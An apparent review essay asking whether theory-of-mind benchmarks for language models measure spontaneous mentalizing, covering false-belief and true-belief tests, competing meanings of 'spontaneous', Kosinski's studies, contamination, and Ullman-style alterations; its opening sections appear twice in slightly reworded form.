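# Do theory of mind benchmarks for language models measure spontaneous mentalizing?

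## The false-belief test and what counts as spontaneous

Mentalizing, or theory of mind, is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or intends, and to use this to explain or predict the agent's behavior. The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff looked for the ability in chimpanzees. Psychologists later tested children, adults and several clinical groups, and AI researchers now test large language models, the systems that generate text for assistants such as ChatGPT. Most of these tests use a short story in which a character has a false belief, and current models answer most questions about such characters correctly.

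People rarely ask an assistant, human or artificial, what they themselves believe, but they expect it to notice when they have missed something. Psychologists call this unprompted mentalizing spontaneous, and researchers disagree about whether a high score on the story tests is evidence of it. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because "spontaneous" has at least three meanings in this literature.

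### Sally, Anne and the true-belief control

The best-known version of the test comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* A child watches a skit with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. The skit adapts an earlier story by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* retells that story, in which a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it. Children begin to pass at around age four. Younger ones tend to name the object's real location.

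The belief has to be false because a true one would not show whether the child is reasoning about beliefs. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble to the box, she would look there, and a child with no notion of belief could give the right answer by simply reporting where the marble is. Senju (2011), in *Spontaneous theory of mind and its absence in autism spectrum disorders*, gives the example of a hungry man who takes his partner's chocolate from the cupboard, eats half of it, and hides the rest under the coffee table just before she walks in and says she deserves some chocolate. He expects her to go to the cupboard. He needs her belief to predict this, because the chocolate's actual location would lead him to expect her to look under the table.

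A correct answer about Sally doesn't require an understanding of belief. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) describes a shortcut that some developmental psychologists attribute to children aged four to six. The child assumes that people know something if they saw it and not otherwise, and that they act correctly if they know and wrongly if they don't. Sally did not see the move, so the child concludes that she doesn't know about it and will look in the wrong place. Since the story has only two hiding places, the wrong place must be the basket, and the child passes without representing what Sally thinks.

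The true-belief control is a matched version of the story in which Sally sees the marble move. Researchers first used it to check that children under four who failed the false-belief version could follow the plot, and found that they could. Children start to pass the false-belief version at about four, but then they unexpectedly start to fail the control, predicting that Sally will look in the basket even though she saw the marble leave it. They pass the control again only at around eight to ten.

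The shortcut would explain this. To keep the two versions parallel, the control usually sends Sally out of the room and back again after the move. She cannot see the marble when she returns, so a child using the two rules would conclude that she does not know where it is and will look in the wrong place. Schidelko and Rakoczy instead favour the explanation that the question confuses the children. Everyone present saw the marble move, and adults normally ask where someone will look only when a mistake is possible, so the child looks for a mistake. They tested 165 children aged four to seven on modified versions of the tasks, and the children passed both the false-belief and the true-belief ones, including in conditions where the shortcut should have made them fail. This is good evidence that the children understand belief. It also means that neither result can be interpreted on its own, because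 a child may pass the false-belief story by using a rule about seeing or fail the control because the question is odd.

### The written version

The skit is easy to turn into a test for a language model. Someone describes the events in a few sentences, adds the question and perhaps a choice of answers ("basket" or "box"), and records which answer is correct. A benchmark is a large collection of such items. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, define it as a set of question-answer pairs about narrative social scenarios. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The four benchmarks they use contribute between 1,200 and 3,441 questions each. One offers two answers per question and another offers fifteen, so guessing would score 50% on the first and about 7% on the second. A model's percentage therefore means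 little unless the score expected from guessing is also given.

A language model can be tested without writing an answer, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The experimenter can take the most probable candidate answer as the model's choice. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies this method to false-belief passages by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the object's starting location and its end location. For the character who missed the move, the starting location should be more probable. The study also has 192 passages that differ from the originals only in the last sentence, which names the character who moved the object. For these, the end location should be more probable, and a model that gets this wrong has not followed the story. The true-belief control provided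 the same check for three-year-olds.

Saxena and colleagues sort benchmark questions into two kinds. An explicit question asks directly for a mental state, such as where Sally thinks the marble is. An applied question requires the model to use the mental state, for instance to predict what Sally will do. The classic question, where Sally will look, is applied by this division. But developmental psychologists call the Sally-Anne task an "explicit" test because the child has to give a considered answer to a question about Sally. "Explicit" therefore has different meanings in the two literatures, and a claim that models or children "pass explicit tests" may refer to either kind of question.

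### Three meanings of "spontaneous"

The explicit and applied questions are all about Sally, and people are rarely asked such questions in ordinary life. In Senju's example, the man's partner does not ask him where he thinks she will look for the chocolate. The plainest meaning of "spontaneous", then, is that the task contains no cue that points to a mental state. Senju (2013), in *Atypical development of spontaneous social cognition in autism spectrum disorders*, uses the word this way, for the processing of social information "in the absence of explicit instruction or task demand".

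Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues (2016), in *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage*, left out the cue and still got an answer they could score. Their participants watch silent videos in which a man hides a green object in one of two identical boxes. The camera angle keeps the viewer from seeing which box he uses, but a woman in the video sees it. She leaves, the man swaps the boxes, and she returns and places a pink marker on one of them to help the viewer. The experimenter then asks, "In which box is the green object located?" The question doesn't mention the woman, but to answer correctly the viewer has to realize that she doesn't know about the swap and choose the box she did not mark. In true-belief trials, there is no swap and the marked box is the right one. Biervoye, Meert and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved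 in belief reasoning*, point out that these trials make it possible to detect anyone who always picks the unmarked box.

Two of the other tasks in the 2016 study do contain a cue. In one, the experimenter asks which box the woman will open first, and in the other, what a neighbour thinks is in a box. The researchers argue that both questions reduce the need to track beliefs spontaneously, and that the first does so by drawing the participant's attention to the woman's actions. If they are right, an applied question is still a cue.

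The green-object task would not quite meet Senju's wording because it has a task demand, as nobody can solve it reliably without working out what the woman believes. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, which might teach anyone within a few trials to track what she has missed. So even "uncued" covers both situations in which nothing depends on mentalizing and situations in which success depends on it but nobody mentions it, as is mostly the case for an assistant at work.

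"Spontaneous" can also describe the reasoning process rather than the task. Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024), in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, define spontaneous theory of mind as reasoning about others' mental states that is "grounded in unintentional, possibly uncontrollable cognitive functions". They contrast it with theory of mind prompted by a cue, and complain that AI research has studied only the prompted kind. Their example is a shopper in a queue who finds herself explaining the purchases of the person in front by supposing that he is celebrating a promotion. If a friend whispers that the purchase is wasteful, that is a prompt. They rejected the word "unprompted" because they thought it put too much weight on stimuli unrelated to the reasoning. Yet their list of what a socially intelligent AI must be able to do includes reasoning about mental states "without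 explicit or deliberate prompts". This requirement concerns only the situation, so a system could meet it with slow, entirely deliberate reasoning.

People can also think hard, unasked, about what a colleague does and does not know. Senju says that spontaneous belief attribution need not be automatic or obligatory, and cites experiments in which competing demands easily disrupted it in ordinary adults. O'Grady, in *Perspective-taking is spontaneous but not automatic*, draws the same distinction for judgements about what another person can see.

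Researchers also use "spontaneous" to describe a way of measuring. An implicit measure infers mentalizing from behaviour such as eye movements, without asking for a judgement. Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism*, compared two measures of "spontaneous" theory of mind, a bias in where people look and a bias in how fast they react. But a task can cue mentalizing and still measure it indirectly. Wu, Leow and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing*, told participants to work out silently what a person in a video would do next. They still call the task implicit because they asked for an action rather than a belief and took their data from gaze. The green-object task, by contrast, gives no cue but collects a direct answer.

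An indirect measure may not detect mentalizing at all. In the dot perspective task, which Gurney and colleagues review, people look at a picture of a room with dots on its walls and respond faster when a figure in the room faces the same dots they see. An arrow in place of the figure has the same effect, even though people presumably don't attribute a point of view to an arrow.

Clinical researchers often conflate these meanings. Hajnal, Csulak and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous mentalizing in patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, note that "spontaneous" is frequently used as a synonym for "implicit". They distinguish the two mainly by the form of the response. For that reason, a companion review by the same group, Csulak, Hajnal and colleagues (2022), *Implicit Mentalizing in Patients With Schizophrenia*, excluded studies with verbal answers. In the task the group relies on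 most for spontaneous mentalizing, people describe a film of moving triangles, and the researchers score how far the descriptions attribute intentions to the shapes. This group therefore treats a spoken description as evidence of spontaneous mentalizing, whereas Onda and colleagues use a glance. The brain-imaging study *Are All Beliefs Equal?* acknowledges that it is unclear whether the contrast between implicit and explicit "refers to the nature of the task or to the underlying cognitive processes". It is therefore safer to check what the participants heard before they responded than to rely on the label.

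### What "uncued" can mean for a language model

A language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, the text it continues or answers. If spontaneity required the absence of any input, no model could show it, and neither could a person watching a video. A requirement that there be no cue to mentalize restricts only what the prompt contains, so it can be applied to models without much difficulty.

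The other two meanings do not apply well to language models. It is hard to say what would make a model's computation unintentional. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and one might note, without being asked, that the user has not seen the latest version of a file. Writing that note looks as deliberate as anything a model does. The probability of a word is an indirect measure, but the passages in *Developmental Trajectories* still end with a sentence that names the character in question.

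Gurney and colleagues raise a harder problem when they argue that the prompts are often already built into an AI system's design, training and task. One of their examples is ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict what simple agents in a grid world will do next. Its reward depends on those predictions, so it answers the same type of question whatever it observes. An assistant could be prompted in a similar way. The company that deploys it may have put an instruction at the top of every conversation to consider what the user might not know, or its developers may have trained it to look out for misunderstandings.

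I would not treat these alike, and the reason is practical.

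## The false-belief test and what counts as spontaneous

Mentalizing, or theory of mind, is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or intends, and to use this to explain or predict what the agent does. The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff looked for the ability in chimpanzees. Psychologists later tested children, adults and several clinical groups, and AI researchers now test large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Most of these tests involve a character in a short story who believes something false, and current models answer most questions about such characters correctly.

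People rarely ask an assistant, human or artificial, what they themselves believe, but they expect it to notice when they have missed something. Psychologists call mentalizing "spontaneous" when nobody has asked for it, and researchers disagree about whether a high score on the story tests is evidence of it. They disagree partly because the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

### Sally, Anne and the true-belief control

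*Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) gave the test its best-known form. A child watches a skit with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. The skit adapts an earlier story by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, retold in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, in which a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves the chocolate. Children begin to pass at around age four. Younger children tend to name the object's actual location.

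The belief has to be false because a true one would not show whether the child was reasoning about beliefs. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, she would look in the box, and a child with no notion of belief would give the same answer by reporting where the marble is. Senju (2011), in *Spontaneous theory of mind and its absence in autism spectrum disorders*, gives an everyday example. A man takes his partner's chocolate from the cupboard, eats half of it, and pushes the box under the coffee table just before she walks in and says she deserves some. He expects her to go to the cupboard, which he can predict only from her belief, because the chocolate is no longer there.

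A correct answer about Sally can come from something simpler than an understanding of belief. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) describes a shortcut that some developmental psychologists attribute to children of four to six. The child judges whether someone knows a fact by whether they saw it, and whether they will act correctly by whether they know it. Sally did not see the move, so the child concludes that she does not know about it and will look in the wrong place. In a story with only two hiding places, the wrong place must be the basket, so the child passes without representing what Sally thinks.

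The true-belief control is a matched version of the story in which Sally sees the marble move. Researchers first used it with children under four to check that those who failed the false-belief version could follow the plot, and they could. Children pass the false-belief version from about four, but surprisingly, they then start to fail the control, predicting that Sally will look in the basket even though she watched the marble leave it. They don't pass the control again until around eight to ten.

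The shortcut would explain this because, to keep the two versions parallel, the control usually sends Sally out of the room and back again after the move. When she returns she cannot see the marble, so by the two rules she does not know where it is and will go wrong. Schidelko and Rakoczy favour another explanation, that the question confuses the children. Everyone present saw the marble move, and adults normally ask where someone will look only when a mistake is possible, so the child looks for a mistake. When they tested 165 children aged four to seven on modified versions of the tasks, the children passed both the false-belief and the true-belief ones, including in conditions where the shortcut should have made them fail. This is good evidence that the children understand belief. It also means that neither result is conclusive alone, since a child may pass the false-belief story by using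 a rule about seeing, or fail the control because the question is odd.

### The written version

The skit is easy to turn into a test for a language model. Someone describes the events in a few sentences, adds the question and perhaps a choice of answers ("basket" or "box"), and records which one is correct. A benchmark is a large collection of such items. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, define it as a set of question-answer pairs about narrative social scenarios. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The four benchmarks they use contribute between 1,200 and 3,441 questions each. One offers two answers per question and another offers fifteen, so guessing would score 50% on the first and about 7% on the second. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score.

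Experimenters can test a language model without having it write an answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so they can take the most probable candidate answer as its choice. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies this method to false-belief passages by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the object's starting and end locations. For the character who missed the move, the starting location should be more probable. The study also has 192 passages that differ from the originals only in the last sentence, which names the character who moved the object. For these, the end location should be more probable, and a model that gets this wrong has not followed the story. These passages serve the same purpose as the true-belief control in tests of three-year-olds.

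Saxena and colleagues sort benchmark questions into two kinds. An explicit question asks directly about a mental state, such as where Sally thinks the marble is. An applied question requires the model to use the mental state, for instance to predict what Sally will do. The classic question of where Sally will look is an applied one under this division. But developmental psychologists call the Sally-Anne task an "explicit" test because the child has to give a considered answer to a question about Sally. A claim that children or models "pass explicit tests" may therefore refer to either kind of question.

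### Three meanings of "spontaneous"

The explicit and applied questions are all about Sally, and people are rarely asked such questions in ordinary life. In Senju's example, the man's partner does not ask him where he thinks she will look for the chocolate. The plainest meaning of "spontaneous", then, is that the task contains no cue that points to a mental state. Senju (2013), in *Atypical development of spontaneous social cognition in autism spectrum disorders*, uses the word this way, for the processing of social information "in the absence of explicit instruction or task demand".

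Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues (2016), in *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage*, left out the cue and still got an answer they could score. Their participants watch videos without speech in which a man hides a green object in one of two identical boxes. The camera angle keeps the viewer from seeing which box he uses, but a woman in the video sees it. She leaves, the man swaps the boxes, and she returns and places a pink marker on one of them to help the viewer. The experimenter then asks, "In which box is the green object located?" The question doesn't mention the woman, but to answer correctly the viewer has to realize that she doesn't know about the swap and choose the box she did not mark. In true-belief trials, the man doesn't swap the boxes, so the marked box is the right one. Biervoye, Meert and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive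 processes involved in belief reasoning*, point out that these trials catch anyone who always picks the unmarked box.

Two of the other tasks in the 2016 study contain a cue. In one, the experimenter asks which box the woman will open first, and in the other, what a neighbour thinks is in a box. The researchers hold that both questions lower the demand for spontaneous belief tracking, the first because it draws the participant's attention to the woman's actions. If they are right, an applied question like the first is still a cue.

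The green-object task would not quite meet Senju's wording because it has a task demand, since nobody can solve it reliably without working out what the woman believes. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, which might have taught them within a few trials to track what she had missed. So even "uncued" can describe either a situation where success depends on mentalizing but nobody mentions it, as is mostly the case for an assistant at work, or one where nothing depends on mentalizing.

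"Spontaneous" can also describe the reasoning process rather than the task. In *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) define spontaneous theory of mind as reasoning about others' mental states that is "grounded in unintentional, possibly uncontrollable cognitive functions". They contrast it with theory of mind that is prompted, meaning cued, and complain that AI research has studied only the prompted kind. In their example, a shopper in a queue sees what the person in front is buying and finds herself explaining it by supposing that he is celebrating a promotion. If a friend whispers that the purchase is wasteful, that remark is a prompt. They rejected the word "unprompted" because they thought it put too much weight on stimuli unrelated to the reasoning. Yet their list of what a socially intelligent AI must be able to do includes reasoning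 about mental states "without explicit or deliberate prompts". This requirement concerns the situation, so a system could meet it with slow, entirely deliberate reasoning.

People can also think hard, without being asked, about what a colleague does and does not know. Senju states that spontaneous belief attribution need not be automatic or obligatory, and cites experiments in which competing demands easily disrupted it in ordinary adults. In *Perspective-taking is spontaneous but not automatic*, O'Grady makes the same distinction for judgements about what another person can see.

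Researchers also use "spontaneous" to describe how mentalizing is measured. An implicit measure infers mentalizing from behaviour such as eye movements, without asking for a judgement. In *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism*, for instance, Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues (2024) set out to compare two measures of "spontaneous" theory of mind, a bias in where people look and a bias in how fast they react. But a task can use an indirect measure and still cue participants to mentalize. In *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing*, Wu, Leow and colleagues (2024) told participants to work out silently what a person in a video would do next. They still call the task implicit because they asked about an action rather than a belief and took their data from gaze. The green-object task, by contrast, gives no cue but asks for a direct answer.

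An indirect measure may not even measure mentalizing. In the dot perspective task, which Gurney and colleagues review, people look at a picture of a room with dots on its walls and respond faster when a figure in the room faces the same dots that they see. The effect is the same when an arrow, which has no point of view, replaces the figure.

Clinical authors often conflate these meanings. Hajnal, Csulak and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous mentalizing in patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, note that "spontaneous" is often used as a synonym for "implicit". They distinguish the two largely by the form of the response. In the task they rely on most, people describe a film of moving triangles, and the researchers score how far the descriptions attribute intentions to the shapes. The group's companion review, *Implicit Mentalizing in Patients With Schizophrenia* (Csulak, Hajnal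 and colleagues, 2022), excluded studies with verbal answers for that reason. This group therefore treats a spoken description as the sign of spontaneous mentalizing, whereas Onda and colleagues use a glance. The brain-imaging study *Are All Beliefs Equal?* acknowledges that it is unclear whether the contrast between implicit and explicit "refers to the nature of the task or to the underlying cognitive processes".

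### What "uncued" can mean for a language model

A language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, the text that it continues or answers. If spontaneity required the absence of any input, neither a model nor a person watching a video could show it. But a prompt can omit any cue to consider mental states, so the absence of a cue can be applied as a criterion to models with little difficulty.

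Automaticity and indirect measurement do not apply well to language models. It is hard to say what would make a model's computation unintentional. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and one might write, without being asked, that the user has not seen the latest version of a file. That looks as deliberate as anything a model does. The probability a model assigns to a word is an indirect measure, but the passages in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* still end with a sentence that names the character in question.

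Gurney and colleagues raise a harder problem. They argue that an AI system's design, training and task often already contain the prompts. One of their examples is ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict what simple agents in a grid world will do next. Its reward depends on those predictions, so it makes only that type of prediction, whatever it observes. An assistant could be prompted in a similar way. The company that deploys it may start every conversation with an instruction to consider what the user might not know, or its developers may have trained it to look out for misunderstandings.

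A standing instruction counts as a cue because the model reads it and a tester can remove it. General training in attentiveness is more like a person's upbringing, and if that counted as a cue, nothing learned could be spontaneous. Training on the test's own format is harder to classify, because the familiar layout might then prompt the model to consider what someone believes, just as a question would.

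### Ana's report

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to send "the final report" to a client. The assistant can read the file's log, which shows that Ana last opened the report on Monday and that a colleague replaced the file on Tuesday. Like Sally, Ana did not see the change, so she presumably believes the file is still the version she opened on Monday.

For the explicit question, a tester could ask the assistant which version Ana thinks is there, and the answer is Monday's. For the applied question, the tester could ask what Ana will tell the client about the report. This does not mention her belief, but the answer depends on it. She will describe Monday's version, perhaps quoting figures the colleague has since changed. In the uncued case, the tester asks nothing about Ana. Ana only says "send it", and the log contains times and names but no remark that she is out of date.

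A good response is less obvious in the uncued case. The new file may well be the one to send, if the colleague corrected an error, so the assistant should probably tell Ana about the replacement before sending anything. But an assistant might do that whenever a file has changed recently, regardless of who has seen what. A true-belief control tests for this. In the control, the log shows that Ana opened the file again on Wednesday, after the replacement, so she knows what she is sending and the warning is a nuisance. An assistant that warns her in the original case and simply sends the file in the control is at least sensitive to what she has seen.

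The assistant could still be using the shortcut that Schidelko and Rakoczy describe, assuming that anyone who hasn't seen something doesn't know about it. That rule is enough to trigger a warning, but to tell Ana that the figures she is about to quote to the client are Monday's, the assistant needs to know what she believes as well as what she missed.

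## The view that passing false-belief tests shows the ability that matters

On one view, high benchmark scores already show that models can work out what someone like Ana believes, and the remaining task is to get them to do it at the right moment. Someone can hold this view without claiming that models think about beliefs unasked, but it is right only if the scores reflect a general capacity rather than familiarity with a famous test.

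### Kosinski's forty tasks

The debate began with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), which tested successive OpenAI models on 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of them. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, one from November 2022 solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95% in March 2023. "Spontaneously" in the title refers to the ability arising as a by-product of learning language, not to whether the task contains a cue.

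A model could have earned some of these points by assuming that the character is always wrong. The revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), made that much harder. Half of its tasks involve a moved object, as in the Sally-Anne story, and half involve a container with the wrong label. In one of the container tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The model has to complete two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ____, which checks that the model has followed the story. In the second, she calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of ____. In 1,000 attempts at each, GPT-4 always completed the first with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate". The second sentence doesn't mention a belief, so Saxena and colleagues would class it as an applied question.

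Each task also has three true-belief controls. Sam looks into the bag before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. Kosinski also swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four stories. That makes eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model had to complete all 16 correctly to get credit for the task. A model choosing between the two words at random would do this about once in 65,000 tries.

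Under the new rule, the November 2022 model fell from 90% of the tasks to 20%, while a June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%. The version published in the journal PNAS under the same title (2024) gives the same scores and puts GPT-4 level with six-year-olds in earlier studies, but this comparison is loose because those children had not taken these tasks. The fall to 20% looks worse than it is. If a model's errors were spread evenly, it would solve 20% of the tasks by getting about 90% of the sentences right, and 75% by getting about 98% right. In practice the errors probably cluster. GPT-4's least reliable answer about Sam came in a control where she had already looked into the bag, and the model still had her report chocolate in 11.5% of attempts.

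### People and models on the same tests

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same written tests. They recruited 1,907 people over the whole study. Both people and models made almost no errors on the false-belief stories. GPT-4 scored above the human participants at recognizing irony, taking hints, and explaining why characters say things they do not mean.

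GPT-4 did worse than people only at recognizing a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. She presumably didn't, but GPT-4 answered that the story left this unclear, and nearly all its errors on the test were of this kind. The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 got every item right. It could make the inference but didn't give it as an answer to the original question, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid claims that the text does not fully support.

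LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta, outscored the human participants on the same test, probably because it answered "didn't know" whatever the story said. The speaker in these stories never knows, so that answer is always correct. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, or gave no indication either way. GPT-4's answers changed with the story, as people's did. LLaMA2's answers were no different when the remark implied knowledge than when it implied nothing. From the original scores alone, LLaMA2 would have seemed better at mentalizing than GPT-4.

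### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The models in both studies are now old. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave Sally-Anne stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. All four answered every first-order story correctly and explained their answers correctly. In second-order stories, which ask what one character thinks another believes, Grok-3-mini made the only mistake. Models also seem to handle deeper nesting. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, found that even GPT-4 matched adults overall on such questions and beat them on sixth-order ones.

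*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, adapted 46 kinds of task from psychology into 8,513 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 22 models. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, answered more than 80% correctly, where guessing would score 25%. On the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks already used, average accuracy was mostly between 90% and 100%, even with weak models from 2023 included. GPT-5.1's score may be slightly inflated, because it generated most of the questions and the researchers revised or discarded items on which its answers differed from the human annotators'.

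The models did worst on questions about perception, such as what a scene looks like from another person's position. Their median score there was about 20%, below chance, although the human annotators agreed on every answer. The models had to answer with only a letter, which is a poor way to solve a spatial puzzle, so the scores may understate their ability. The answer format explains GPT-5.1's result on the See-Know task less well. This task tests the link between perceiving something and knowing it, which children normally grasp early and which an assistant needs to understand to deal with Ana's report. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on it, compared with 96% on questions about hidden emotions.

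### The argument from capacity

Few critics deny that models pass the standard tests; the dispute is over what passing means. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, grant that models can succeed on tasks designed for people, although Ullman was one of the first to attack Kosinski's claim.

Psychologists credit children with theory of mind when they pass false-belief tests, and Kosinski considers whether models that pass should get the same credit. Anyone who accepts the answer from a five-year-old but not from a model has to name a relevant difference between them. Strachan and colleagues suggest one. To say where Sally will look for her marble, a person has to set aside their own knowledge of where it is. A model with no viewpoint of its own may have nothing to set aside, which would make the same answer easier to produce.

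The tests are also limited as a measure of people. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) point out in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* that a person's result on one theory-of-mind task does not reliably correlate with their result on another, or predict how well they function socially. Judging models by the same standard as children therefore supports less than it seems to, because if passing is weak evidence of how a child behaves, it can't be strong evidence of how a model behaves.

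The better argument is that a test can measure an ability without measuring whether someone habitually uses it. A driving test shows that someone can check the mirror before turning, and nobody thinks it is invalid because she might not check when she is late for work. Similarly, an assistant that fails to warn Ana may be unable to work out what she believes, or it may never have tried. These faults need different remedies, and asking the assistant directly about Ana's belief helps to tell them apart.

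A model's habits are also easier to change than a driver's. If the capacity exists, a standing instruction from the company that deploys the assistant can prompt the model to use it. GPT-4's faux pas result is a small example of this. Rewording the question was enough to bring out an inference the model could already make, and later experiments have recovered unused ability in other ways.

This argument assumes the ability is general. If a model has only learned how false-belief stories go, it has no general ability to use when instructed to think about Ana's beliefs.

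### Contamination

The Sally-Anne test has been in print for four decades, and models learn from enormous amounts of published text. If a test item or a close copy is in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall the answer. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report this criticism of Strachan and colleagues, whose tests came mostly from published work. But Strachan and colleagues had also written new items with the same logic and different content. Scores on the new false-belief stories were nearly perfect too, and in the other tests where they compared new and old items, GPT-4 did about as well on both.

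Kosinski took a similar precaution. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the scenarios in August 2021, and the models were trained on data collected before September of that year. Jones and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3's training data included their published materials and found none.

Early models sometimes relied on familiar wording. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten, using the original stories, versions with new names and objects, and new stories about the same kind of belief. According to Keller and Eisenmann, large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order story but sometimes failed the rewritten ones. When de Haan and colleagues gave newer models original and modified stories from this battery, the problem had almost disappeared.

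Recall of particular items therefore can't explain the scores, but a model might still have learned the pattern of the stories, which new names and objects would not reveal. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study. Because the scores rose so suddenly, they suspect that developers trained newer models on such tasks. They propose keeping the story's structure but stating that the container is transparent. A model that still attributes a false belief would be responding to the pattern.

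### Ullman's alterations

Researchers had been running tests of this kind since *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), which made eight small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one, the container is transparent, so the character can see what is in it whatever the label says. In others, the character can't read, has heard about the contents from a trusted friend, or filled the container herself. The November 2022 model failed all eight. Ullman argued that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates", a line that Jones and colleagues quote.

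Natalie Shapira and colleagues then ran similar stress tests on 15 models and six tasks, and Jones and colleagues report that no model performed robustly. When the mislabelled container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The models usually answered as though the character could not see inside.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios that one model failed. The revised battery addresses part of the criticism. GPT-4 solved 75% of it, or 30 tasks, each with six true-belief stories, so it correctly handled at least 180 stories in which the character was not mistaken. Some of these resemble Ullman's, such as the one in which a cousin tells Sam what is in the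 bag, but none of the three controls uses a transparent container.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested where GPT-4 goes wrong on the transparent-container story. They added one piece of information at a time and ran each of 14 stories 20 times. GPT-4 scored 20% before any additions. Calling the container "see-through", or adding that anyone could see inside it, made no difference. Saying that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and saying that she looks and "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. As a check, they wrote instead that she recognizes what the label says, and the score was 27%. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns, but fails to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will know what is in it.

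This defence is weaker than it looks. If the story states that she recognizes the contents, the model no longer has to infer what she knows from what she sees. It only has to work out from that knowledge that she is delighted because she loves ice cream. The inference it failed to make alone is part of mentalizing, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge.

A better defence comes from the human data. Strachan and colleagues gave Ullman-style alterations of the moved-object story to 757 people, who failed half of them. Readers evidently struggled with changes that looked trivial to researchers, and failing a test that ordinary adults also fail can't show that a model lacks an ability they have.

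Recent models pass most of the alterations. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, in case newer models had seen the originals in training. Claude got full marks on five of the seven alterations they report, including a see-through shoe box with a misleading label. It lost marks on six of the ten questions about those five when its reasoning was switched off. Knowing the usual plot would not be enough to pass, since the usual answer is wrong in these stories.

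No model did well on the other two alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. In the other, the flower is on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu would see the flower when he came back, but the models answered that he would look where he had left it. GPT-5 earned half the marks for the transparent bag, and no other model earned any for either story. In its reasoning about the suitcase, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the scene to notice the difference. Picturing it may help, but a reader can tell from the word "on" alone that the flower is in plain view.

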